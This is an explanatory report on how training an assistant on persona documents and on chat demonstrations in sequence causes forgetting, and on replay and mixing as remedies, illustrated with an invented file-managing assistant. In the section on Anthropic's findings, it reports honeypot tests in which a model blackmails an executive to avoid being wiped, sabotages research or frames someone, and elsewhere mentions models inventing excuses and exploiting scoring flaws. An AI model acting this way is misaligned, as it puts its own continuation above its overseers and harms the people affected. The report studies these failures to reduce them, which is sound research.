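# Forgetting and replay when a model is trained on persona documents and on demonstrations in sequence

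## The two kinds of training data and what each can undo

To turn a large language model into an assistant, a developer has to give it a character, meaning a name, some values, and rules about what it will and won't do. Two kinds of training data can teach that character. Persona documents are texts, such as articles, stories, forum threads and reports, that describe the assistant and have no chat formatting. Demonstrations are example conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended. Developers often train on both, one after the other, and the later training can undo part of the earlier. Training on demonstrations can weaken what the documents taught, and training on documents can damage the model's ability to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools.

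### One rule in two formats

Osier is an invented assistant that manages files for small offices. Its developer wants it to be honest, patient and careful with other people's work, and gives it one rule: before deleting anything, Osier must list what it would delete and wait for approval.

A persona document for that rule might be a column in a magazine for office managers:

> The bookkeeper had asked Osier to clear some space before the audit. It listed 212 scanned invoices and asked whether she wanted to delete them all. She was annoyed for about ten seconds. Osier always asks before it deletes, because its makers think a minute's delay is better than losing a year of records.

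The developer writes a demonstration as a conversation. A user complains that the shared drive is full and asks Osier to remove last year's invoices. Osier replies, "That would delete 212 files in the Invoices folder. Shall I go ahead?" The example ends there, without anyone stating or explaining the rule.

If Osier can operate the file system directly, the example needs more parts. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for this kind of training in a popular open-source library, lists the messages, any calls the assistant makes to outside tools, the tools' responses, and a description of every available tool. In an example that shows Osier's rule, the delete function is among the available tools, but the assistant doesn't call it until the user has agreed.

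The two kinds of data differ mainly in format and much less in content. The magazine column also contains a worked case of Osier keeping its rule. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. Half of the documents worked through concrete assignments, while the other half only described how the charter shapes a clerk's decisions. Both halves count as documents because neither puts the model in the assistant's role.

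### What the loss counts

Training on either format means predicting tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position t, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

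When the model trains on a document, the loss is summed over every token, so the model practices producing the whole column, including the bookkeeper and the audit, in the writer's voice.

Before training, a chat template converts each conversation into a single string, using a fixed pattern to mark where each turn begins and ends and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The developer then usually computes the loss only on the assistant's replies. The user's words still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Hugging Face's library does this by default when the data are pairs of prompt and answer, but the developer must switch it on for whole conversations. This restriction can leave very little text to learn from. In the ship-dispatch demonstrations of Baines and colleagues, which run from 300 to 1,200 tokens, the assistant's reply makes up about 2% of the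 total.

Each reply ends with a special end-of-response token. The software stops generating when the model produces that token, and if the model doesn't produce it, the reply runs on. Every demonstration gives the model practice at producing the token, but persona documents give none because they contain no assistant turns.

### The usual order of the stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, drawn from a general collection of text. It produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

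Midtraining is a stage of training on selected documents, between pretraining and chat training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this stage to train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the written specification of how it should behave. Osier's magazine columns would also belong in this stage.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which in this report means training on fixed example responses in chat format. Some developers split SFT into rounds. Baines and colleagues, for example, run a general round that teaches instruction following and then a narrow one on their target task. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that has been through chat training, with or without RL, is a finished assistant.

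Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) overlaps with midtraining. SDF means training on many model-written documents that all assume a chosen set of facts, for instance that Osier asks before it deletes. The term describes the kind of data, while "midtraining" describes when the training happens. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of how the company Anthropic trains its Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) apply SDF to a base model before SFT and RL, so the SDF stage is also midtraining. A developer can also run SDF on a finished assistant, in which case it isn't midtraining.

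### Why a later stage undoes an earlier one

All of these stages change the same weights. No weights are reserved for Osier's rule or for the habit of writing three bullet points when a user asks for three. At each step, the training program computes the loss on only the current data, finds the gradient (the direction of change in the weights that would raise that loss fastest), and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

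Write $L_{old}$ for the loss on the earlier stage's data, $L_{new}$ for the loss on the current data and η for the size of the step. To a first approximation, one step changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{old} \cdot \nabla L_{new}$$

If the gradients of the old and new losses point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the new training also improves the old skill. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises and nothing in the procedure corrects this. Whether later training causes forgetting therefore depends on how far the new data move the weights away from values that fit the old data.

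Suppose Osier is a finished assistant that gives the end-of-response token a probability of 0.95 once its answer is complete. If Osier is then trained for a long time only on magazine columns, that probability could drift down to 0.6. The loss on the columns would not show the drop, because the columns contain no assistant responses.

Replay is the standard remedy for forgetting. The developer adds earlier training data, or a substitute for it, to the later stage, so that $L_{old}$ becomes part of the training loss and drift is penalized. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) points out that this penalty directly constrains the model only in the contexts that the developer replays, and affects its behaviour elsewhere only through the shared weights. Replayed encyclopedia articles, for example, contain no assistant replies, so they would not directly preserve the model's use of the end-of-response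 token.

Each kind of training can weaken what the model learned from the other. Chat training, for example, can weaken knowledge from the documents. Suppose a developer trains a base model on 50,000 texts about Osier and then on general chat examples about recipes, tax forms and Python. In nearly all of those examples the assistant immediately does what the user asks, and it is never called Osier. The resulting model may no longer recall the name, or it may recall both the name and the rule but still delete the invoices. This can happen even if no chat example contradicts the rule, as long as enough of them reinforce a different habit.

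Document training also weakens chat skills. A finished assistant that is then trained on the 50,000 texts alone may learn a lot about Osier but answer a request for three bullet points with an essay, fail to end its reply, or produce a tool call that the file system can't read. In both directions, the knowledge or skill that seems lost may still be in the weights but unused.

### What to measure

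A developer checking on Osier has three separate things to measure, and a good score on one says little about the others.

The easiest thing to test is whether the model can state its character when asked, for example, what its values are or what it does before deleting a file. The wording of the questions matters because a model can learn facts about a named character without applying them to itself. Kutasov and colleagues therefore put such questions in two forms, one about what Claude thinks and one about what "you" think.

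It is harder to test whether the model acts on its character when nobody mentions it. The tester gives the model a full disk, a delete function and an impatient user, leaves the rule out of the prompt, and watches what it does. Kutasov and colleagues identify a key risk of document training, which is that the model may learn to recite its constitution, the long document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's character, without following it in its responses.

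The remaining measurement is general assistant skill, which covers instruction following, reasoning, code and tool calls. Papers in this area often use two public benchmarks that test quite different things.

IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), measures how well a model follows instructions. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include a minimum word count, a ban on commas, output in JSON (a structured data format), and an exact closing phrase. The model writes a full response to each prompt, and the program checks it. Under strict scoring, the response must pass as written. Under loose scoring, it passes if any of eight versions of it does, including versions without the asterisks that mark bold text or without a first line such as "Sure, here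 it is:". Zhou and colleagues count both the single instructions a model followed and the prompts in which it followed every instruction. Each model therefore has four IFEval scores, and comparisons between papers must use the same one. The checks don't cover the quality of the content, so a dull or mistaken letter passes if it is all in lowercase as requested.

MMLU measures knowledge and problem solving. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model doesn't write an answer in their procedure. They compare the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and count the most probable letter as its answer. (Some later evaluations have the model write out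 an answer instead.) When scored by probabilities, MMLU can't detect that a model has stopped following formats or ending its replies, as Shi and colleagues note of their own use of it. A steady MMLU score after document training is therefore weak evidence that the assistant still works. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write working code or carry out a task with tools, so those abilities need separate tests.

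### Acquisition, forgetting and replay share

Shi and colleagues define two quantities that serve for the whole subject, both in percentage points. Acquisition is the gain on what the training newly teaches. If the model gets $C_0$ of N test questions right before training and C right afterwards, then

$$A = 100 \times \frac{C - C_0}{N}$$

Forgetting is the average fall on K tests of what the model could do before, where $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on test k before and after:

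$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

The maximum with zero means that a gain on one test can't cancel a loss on another.

Replay share is the fraction of a stage's training tokens that are replay:

$$r = \frac{T_{replay}}{T_{replay} + T_{new}}$$

Suppose the developer trains the finished Osier on 8 million tokens of persona documents mixed with 2 million tokens of its earlier chat data. The replay share is 2/10, or 20%. Invented test results might look like this:

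| Test | Before | After | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions about Osier | 10 right | 150 right | acquisition of 70 points |
| IFEval | 80% | 68% | fall of 12 points |
| MMLU | 70% | 71% | fall of 0 points |
| A coding test | 60% | 54% | fall of 6 points |

Forgetting averages (12 + 0 + 6)/3 = 6 points, but the largest drop is 12. The 70-point acquisition figure covers only what the model can state. Whether the model asks before deleting has to be measured separately, and that acquisition figure could be much lower.

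The same formulas work in the other direction, with the character as the old material. If a later round of chat training takes the model from 150 right answers about Osier to 120, the model has forgotten 15 points.

Replay shares from different papers may not be directly comparable, because researchers measure them differently. Shi and colleagues pair each new example with one replayed example, so replay is half of the data by number of sequences. The replayed answers contain roughly ten times as many tokens as the new ones, so replay is about nine tenths of the data by response tokens. They also multiply the replay loss by 0.25, which gives replay a fifth of the total loss weight. Shares in this report are measured in tokens unless marked as shares of sequences or loss weight.

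### Three ways to combine the two

One answer to the problem is to train on the persona documents first and the demonstrations afterwards, so that no later document training damages the chat skills. Another is joint mixing, which alternates documents and demonstrations within a single run so that the loss covers both throughout. A developer can also start from a finished assistant, train it on the documents, and use replay to protect the skills it already has.

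## The case for training on documents first and demonstrations afterwards

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining on ordinary text, so people who favour this order argue that developers should also use ordinary text to add knowledge about the model's own character. Chat training then teaches the model to use that knowledge as an assistant. Because chat training comes last, training on the documents can't overwrite its results.

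The main objection to this method is its expense, because a developer who already has a finished Osier would need to go back to the base model and repeat all the chat training and RL.

### Why documents might teach knowledge better

Kutasov and colleagues think that pretraining-style text teaches a model facts, that chat data mostly teaches it how to use them, and that the contents of Claude's constitution are new facts. They also see a danger in teaching facts through the assistant's own replies. Suppose Osier's training data include thousands of replies in which it says that it always asks before deleting, and no other text mentions this. The model could lower its loss either by storing the claim as true or by learning that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about its habits.

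Documents also make it easy to present a fact in many ways, which seems to matter a good deal. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of diverse representations of a fact to learn it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety by implanting false facts in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. When all the texts were paraphrases of a single description, the model still did well on direct questions about the fact, but it did much worse when the fact mattered only indirectly, as in estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Character training has to work in these indirect cases, because users will rarely ask Osier about its rule before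 they ask it to free up some space.

Kutasov and colleagues have another reason for working on the base model. They suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, and that much of this comes from science fiction in which the AI turns on people. Training on documents can change those expectations before chat training turns the base model into an assistant.

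### What Anthropic found

Their main test is a fictional scenario in which the model handles an organization's email and learns that an executive is about to wipe the model. Other emails reveal that he is having an affair, and the model fails if it threatens to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Two related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each offers a tempting wrong action.

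A small experiment supports the idea that the model falls back on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through versions of a research-sabotage scenario that gave the AI different names. The model misbehaved more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The researchers interpret this to mean that a different name moves the model partly away from the character that safety training gave it.

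The document experiments started with the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was trained with SDF, then with SFT on a small, generic set of chat transcripts to get it used to the chat format. The transcripts didn't target any particular conduct. A comparison model went through the same SFT without the documents. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario after pretraining both base models, so neither could have learned about the test from the web.

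Training began with 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. The stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the other honeypots, but misalignment on the honeypots still fell significantly.

The next documents were about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents for each. A fresh instance of Claude rewrote every draft, and a final scoring step removed those that didn't match the constitution. The instructions specified a range of tones, including neutral and critical ones. The two styles that worked best were imitations of ordinary web material, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and open-ended discussions of the constitution, similar to a student's report on their country's constitution.

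To compare formats, the team turned each set of documents into chat data. Claude wrote a plausible user question for each document, and the assistant's answer was a lightly rephrased version of the document. The team then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats. For every style of document, the model trained on documents did better than its chat counterpart on recall of the constitution and on a test for made-up claims about it. The document-trained models were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

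Kutasov and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues for the same finding, but that paper's result was more mixed. When Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations in the usual way, with the loss on the assistant's replies only, the model took up the false fact less than it did from documents. When they also computed the loss on the user's turns, conversations worked as well as documents. This suggests that part of the documents' advantage comes from training on every token, and not from the lack of a chat template. However, they started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, so their experiment doesn't show what happens in a base model. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's gap this could explain, because nearly all the text in the converted chats is in the assistant's answer, and leaving out the user's question would remove very little. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't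 fully understand why documents work better.

A varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens, some of it fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. A large corpus with more emphasis on positive stories reduced the rate from 65% to 19%.

The stories seem to have an effect that the descriptive documents don't. Adding about 12,000 of them, roughly 30 million tokens, to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 30%, for example, would drop to between 10% and 23%. Many of the stories show an AI setting a boundary or handling criticism in an ordinary difficult conversation, and narrate its thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues believe this portrayal of psychological health matters, but they concede that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might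 work as well.

A blackmail rate of 19% is still far too high for a product, and training on well-made demonstrations produced much lower rates on similar tests. In separate experiments, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turns down a temptation very like the ones in the tests. Average misalignment across the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma matched the result of the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The starting rates differ, so these results can't be compared directly with the 19%, but they still make it hard to argue for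 documents on efficiency alone. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using both, and report that the gains from documents, demonstrations and RL add to one another.

Baines and colleagues reach a compatible view. In their experiments, midtraining and fine-tuning reinforced each other, and midtraining was less effective when a behaviour was described but neither dataset contained a direct example of it. This would mean that at least some of the training material, in either format, should show Osier listing the files and waiting.

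Across the experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had somewhat internalized the content rather than just memorized it. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because models with more document training would probably do better on all of these measures anyway. Kutasov and colleagues also couldn't close the gap between the model's answers about what Claude thinks and its answers about what "you" think. The gap persisted when they added high-quality, constitution-aligned transcripts to the SFT data, and it appears even in Claude Opus 4.5.

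These experiments show that training on documents and then on chat works better than training on chat alone. They don't show that this order is better than the others, because none of them included a run with the same documents after the chat training.

### Four snapshots through reinforcement learning

Anthropic's models go through a lot of RL after SFT, so an effect that vanished during RL would be of little use. To test whether the effect survives RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a small, Haiku-class model. The baseline had no document training and went through SFT on general chat and agentic data, mostly benign tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three trained on the constitutional documents first and differed only in their SFT data. The first used the same general data as the baseline, the second used high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour,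 and the third used only answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs.

All four snapshots then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. The team picked these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment, which gave the baseline a good chance of catching up. Kutasov and colleagues report that the snapshots that started out more aligned kept their lead over the whole run, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing admirable behaviour. RL also improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their open-ended alignment scores, and this remains unexplained.

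This is good evidence that harmlessness RL doesn't make the documents redundant. It is much weaker evidence that the documents' effect would survive RL that pushes in another direction, and some other teams' experiments on persistence have been less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if the RL environments reward that.

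The work mainly used Haiku-class and Sonnet-class models. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale. Another company's base models and training setup might also respond differently.

### Google DeepMind's harder experience

A team at Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash and reported the results in June 2026. They wrote a document listing the traits they wanted, then generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has them. They trained the model on these before SFT. For the SFT stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote replies with the relevant traits in its instructions, and the team deleted the instructions before training. The approach followed work by Li and colleagues, who had shown that midtraining can shape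 how a model generalizes from the chat data.

The team tested the result in situations unlike the training data. The demonstrations were single exchanges in which a user asks for difficult advice. The tests included a long conversation with a simulated therapy client who has delusions, tasks that tempt an agent to break constraints to hit a target, the email scenarios about threats to the model, and an auditor that spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of a given trait. SFT on the demonstrations improved all four, by varying amounts. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the gains from SFT. General capability, measured by comparisons of chat answers and a coding benchmark, was mostly unchanged.

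The team spent many person-weeks on midtraining before getting a positive result, and frequently saw severe capability regressions. They speculate that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because document training then had no chat skills to remove. Starting from a chat-trained model also made their measurements harder to interpret. Some of the safety tests count declining to use a tool for a harmful purpose as good behaviour, and a model that has forgotten how to call the tool may look the same, or invent an excuse for not using it.

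It's not entirely clear which checkpoint the team started from. They say in one place that the first version of the pipeline started from a Gemini 3 Flash checkpoint that had been through ordinary SFT, and in another that they generally trained from pretrained or midtrained checkpoints. They may have changed the starting point between versions, but they don't say which results came from which checkpoint.

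They did find that the models learned the persona's traits before they reliably acted on them. To measure recall, they asked abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point in the answer by how well it matched a trait in the document. Midtraining raised this score much more than SFT alone did, but the early midtrained models could name the traits without reliably showing them in a conversation.

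In the chat stage, it helped a lot to mix the trait demonstrations with the ordinary SFT data that Google had used for the original checkpoint. Training an already trained model on the demonstrations alone was much more likely to produce strange behaviour. When every training example is meant to display a trait, many common kinds of request never appear. The demonstrations contained no tool calls, and without the ordinary data the models sometimes got worse at using tools.

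These lessons are more reliable if the team ran an ablation, which means retraining the model with one ingredient changed and everything else the same.

| Lesson | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Midtraining and SFT each help, and often add up | Direct comparison on the four safety tests |
| Models copy common patterns in the demonstrations | Ablation: the team removed examples with a given pattern and retrained |
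| Mixing in ordinary SFT data protects general skills | Comparison with a recipe that also differed in its starting model |
| Starting from a pretrained checkpoint avoids the regressions | Speculation, with no controlled comparison |
| Documents need a planned scenario, harsh critique, realism checks and a well-rounded list of traits | Differences between datasets that worked and datasets that didn't, without comprehensive ablations |

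The claim about the pretrained checkpoint matters most for the order of training, but it is among the least tested. It fits the general account of forgetting, and the team held it after many failed runs, but those runs also used worse documents. In some early documents, a character criticizes Gemini and then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. The team thinks this muddled the training signal. Better documents could account for some of the improvement that the team attributes to the starting point.

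The pattern ablation gives some support for using documents. Many replies in the demonstrations opened with a verdict on what the user had said. After the team filtered those out, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 52% to 41%, while its score on the delusion test stayed about the same. Demonstrations evidently teach habits of phrasing along with values. Documents can teach the values without these habits, though the team wasn't sure that this outweighs the difficulty of midtraining.

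### How safe the chat skills are

Putting chat training last protects the chat skills from the documents, but a badly chosen chat stage can still damage them. DeepMind's trouble with trait demonstrations that lacked tool calls is one example. In another, the team trained Gemini on sensible examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague, and the model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if Osier's last stage consisted only of deletion requests, it could easily end up asking for approval before opening a file.

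Documents could also do damage earlier, by weakening the base model that chat training builds on. It is unclear whether SFT would repair this, but differences between starting checkpoints can outlast a very large SFT stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes midtraining a base model on software-engineering data, most of it natural text and code without chat templates. NVIDIA then ran the same 33-billion-token SFT on the model with and without midtraining. Midtraining made little difference with NVIDIA's usual harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The midtrained model did better with all five other harnesses, by an average of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real code. NVIDIA designed this midtraining to help with coding, so the result shows a lasting benefit, but lasting harm from poor documents seems just as possible.

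Some direct evidence suggests that persona or fact documents needn't cause such harm. DeepMind's final models kept their general capability. A commenter on *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, an account of SDF at the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a similar experience with Nemotron 3 120B, an openly released NVIDIA model. The commenter's team ran general midtraining, then SDF, then SFT. The resulting model acted on what the documents taught and had the same capabilities as a version trained without them. The commenter gives no scores and refers to a forthcoming paper, so this result is encouraging but hard to assess.

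### The cost of redoing post-training

Many researchers add documents to finished assistants, even if documents fit better before chat training, and the discussion under Apollo's post suggests why. Another reader asked whether the researchers worried about training gpt-oss, a family of open models with no released base version, on documents after post-training (the collective name for SFT and RL). Apollo replied that this is "definitely not ideal", and that it increases the rate of gibberish and lowers benchmark scores. But it worked well enough for getting models to act on false information, which was what they needed. The commenter who recommended Nemotron acknowledged that the alternative takes more effort, more compute and a longer wait for each result than LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights.

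Researchers have also debated this elsewhere online. Those who prefer to start from a base model think the natural procedure is to continue pretraining on synthetic documents mixed with ordinary pretraining data, then run post-training. They weren't sure whether others avoided this because it was inconvenient or because they had tried both approaches and seen no difference. The people who replied thought inconvenience was the more likely reason. Repeating post-training is far more work than adding a short stage at the end, and post-training keeps getting more complicated, so only a large laboratory with its own pipeline can do it in full.

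NVIDIA used 33 billion tokens in an experimental SFT run to compare two checkpoints, with no RL. That is about 110 times the size of Anthropic's 300-million-token document corpus. Apollo's standard SDF run uses about 20 million tokens.

Supporters of the base-model route reply that a large benefit could outweigh its drawbacks, and that open instruction datasets might recover most of what a commercial post-training run provides. Some research teams already work this way. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every model goes through SFT after midtraining, using 200,000 conversations from NVIDIA's open datasets. Half are general chat, a quarter are multiple-choice science questions, and a quarter are software-engineering tasks. When packed, they total about 257 million tokens, less than 1% of NVIDIA's experimental run.

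A substitute like this is good enough for comparing models with and without documents, as long as both go through it, but it won't reproduce the commercial assistant. For instance, the software tasks in that dataset are single exchanges, so the model gets no practice from them in making a long series of tool calls. A short chat stage is also a weak test of whether the documents' effect lasts, as is the small SFT stage in most of Anthropic's experiments.

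The objection is much weaker for a company building a new model. The company has to pay for post-training anyway, so the extra cost is writing the documents and training on them. Because later fine-tuning often degrades capabilities, the company may also want to train on the documents early and reserve the final steps of training for the skills that users notice most.

If the documents come before the chat stage, the developer has to repeat the later training each time it changes them. Suppose Osier's maker finds after release that a third of its magazine columns make Osier sound smug. To train on corrected columns, it would have to go back to the base model and run SFT and RL again. DeepMind's team needed many rounds of this kind before its documents worked.

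## The case for mixing documents and demonstrations in one run

With joint mixing, one batch of Osier's training might contain a magazine column, a conversation about a full drive, a recipe request and a forum thread. If demonstrations carry a fraction m of the loss, the model trains on

$$L_{mix} = (1-m)\,L_{doc} + m\,L_{demo}$$

In a mixed run, as with replay, damage to what the model has learned from either the documents or the demonstrations raises the training loss. Neither kind of data is absent long enough for the model to forget it.

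Supporters also think that mixing changes how the model stores facts. Training on questions about Osier alongside the documents favours storing the facts in a form the model can use to answer questions. If the questions come only afterwards, the model may already have stored the facts in a form that is useful for completing magazine columns but little else.

### Storing facts where questions can reach them

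The best-known evidence for this comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which tested models on facts about 100,000 invented people. A model trained on the web may know where Lincoln was born from his biography, or it may have seen that very question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li invented the people to rule out the second possibility. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each also had six questions, one per fact, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly.

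Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small models from scratch in two ways. The mixed model trained on all the biographies together with questions and answers about half of the people. The staged model trained on all the biographies first and then on the same questions and answers. They tested both models on questions about the other half of the people, who had appeared in training only in the biographies. The mixed model answered 86.6% correctly and the staged model 9.7%.

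The staged model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. Given a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Making the model larger or training it for more than a thousand passes over the data didn't help it answer questions about those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li don't think forgetting caused the failure either, because accuracy rose only slightly when they taught the questions with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place.

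To find the cause, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. After the person's name, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, but just before the employer appeared in the text, it almost always succeeded. The model had evidently stored the employer as what follows a particular birth date, city and university, not as a fact about the person. A question supplies only the name, so the model doesn't produce the employer. Osier's rule could be stored the same way. If every column mentions the rule right after an anecdote about invoices, the model may produce it only after such an anecdote.

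This explanation also suggests a remedy other than mixing. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the staged model's accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%, and the classifiers could identify nearly every fact as soon as the name appeared. Rewriting only some people's biographies also improved answers about the other people. The mixed models gained little from these rewrites, since they were already doing well.

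This seriously weakens the 86.6% as evidence against training on documents first, because developers who write persona documents already vary them heavily. Anthropic used several thousand subtypes of document about one character, which is far more variety than five biographies per person. The biography results are strong evidence for mixing only when the documents are repetitive.

The mixed model first got good at the training questions, then at the biographies of the same people, and only much later at the biographies and questions for the other half of the people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. The run contained four question entries for every biography, and a higher proportion of questions gave better results. If Osier's character formed in the same way, Osier would learn it mostly from the demonstrations and fit the documents in afterwards. That would remove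 part of the reason for writing documents, which was to teach values without also teaching the phrasing habits of the demonstrations.

### Questions before documents

Models trained only on biographies differ greatly from a real base model. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had already been trained on a large part of the web. The documents were the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on subjects from 2023, which were mostly new to the model. Another model wrote roughly five questions for each article.

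They set aside 256 articles about films. Llama 2 would read these test articles during training but never see their questions. Another 1,720 film articles served as training articles, and the model saw those together with their questions. The order varied, and the test was always the unseen questions:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| All articles, then the training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
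| All articles and the training questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training articles mixed with their questions, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

The usual recipe, training on documents first and questions afterwards, did worst of the three. Mixing everything scored 9 to 11 points higher. The best results came from teaching the model how questions relate to articles before training it on the articles it would be tested on, and adding a short round of questions alone at the start raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues think this works because articles are harder to learn from than questions. An article may name a film's editor in a sentence that doesn't repeat the film's title, and a model already trained on many questions about editors is better prepared to connect the editor to the film.

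Jiang and colleagues ran a control to check whether the usual recipe does badly because the model forgets the test articles while it trains on questions. They mixed the test articles back into the question stage, and accuracy was 30.2%, against 30.3% without them. The model had stored the articles badly to begin with, rather than forgetting them during the question stage, and this kind of replay couldn't fix that.

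Reversing the stages did cause forgetting. A model that had learned the training questions almost perfectly and then read the matching articles could answer only 30% of those questions. The best recipe therefore mixes the questions with their articles. A further experiment compared ways of arranging the mixture. When the run cycled through all the data three times, putting each question before its article gave 45.9% and putting it after gave 43.2%. When all three copies of a question were grouped together, next to all three copies of its article, the same two orders gave 38.2% and 27.2%. Spreading out the repetitions seems to matter more than which format comes first, since the worse order with spread-out repetitions beat the better order with grouped ones.

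With training articles and questions from subjects other than films, the 7B model still reached 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual recipe under the same conditions. For character training, this suggests that ordinary chat data could help a model take in documents about Osier even if few of the chats concern Osier.

There are two reasons to apply these results with caution. First, Jiang and colleagues didn't rewrite their articles, and in the basic document runs they trained the 7B model on each one ten times, so their documents had the same weakness as the single biographies. More varied documents might have narrowed the gap. Second, their best recipe ends with a stage of pure documents, which a developer would especially want to avoid when training an assistant. After several passes over raw articles, their models had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format, and the team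 had to add 64 question-answer pairs to the document training. Those pairs were enough to preserve a format with one-line answers, but a similar fix probably wouldn't be enough to preserve tool calls.

### Keeping general skills while the model reads

In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried mixing with much larger document collections, involving several skills. (CPT stands for continual pre-training, here meaning further training of a base model on documents.) They used two base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and three sets of documents: about 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 1 billion of Python code and 0.7 billion of mathematical text.

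They added two general collections of chat data to each set. One had 326,000 instructions with answers, and the other had 64,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They removed the chat template, joined each prompt to its answer as plain text, and left out the worse answers. The chat data came to only about 90 million tokens. None of it was domain-specific, because the team expected a general habit of using knowledge to carry over to whatever the model was reading.

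The run also includes a second protection against forgetting. Suppose the text reads "Before it clears a drive, Osier asks", and the original model had given "deletes" a probability of 0.60 in that position and "asks" 0.05. Ordinary training pushes "asks" towards 1 and every other token towards 0. The Mix-CPT method takes the original model's predictions and swaps those two values, so that "asks" gets 0.60, "deletes" gets 0.05 and everything else stays as it was. The model then trains to match this corrected distribution as well as to predict the text:

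$$L = 0.8\,L_{text} + 0.2\,L_{swap}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the text, and the second measures the mismatch with the swapped predictions. The swap teaches the model the new fact while changing its other predictions as little as possible. This requires running the original model alongside the new one, but in a test on medical text, applying it to a random half of the data hardly reduced general ability.

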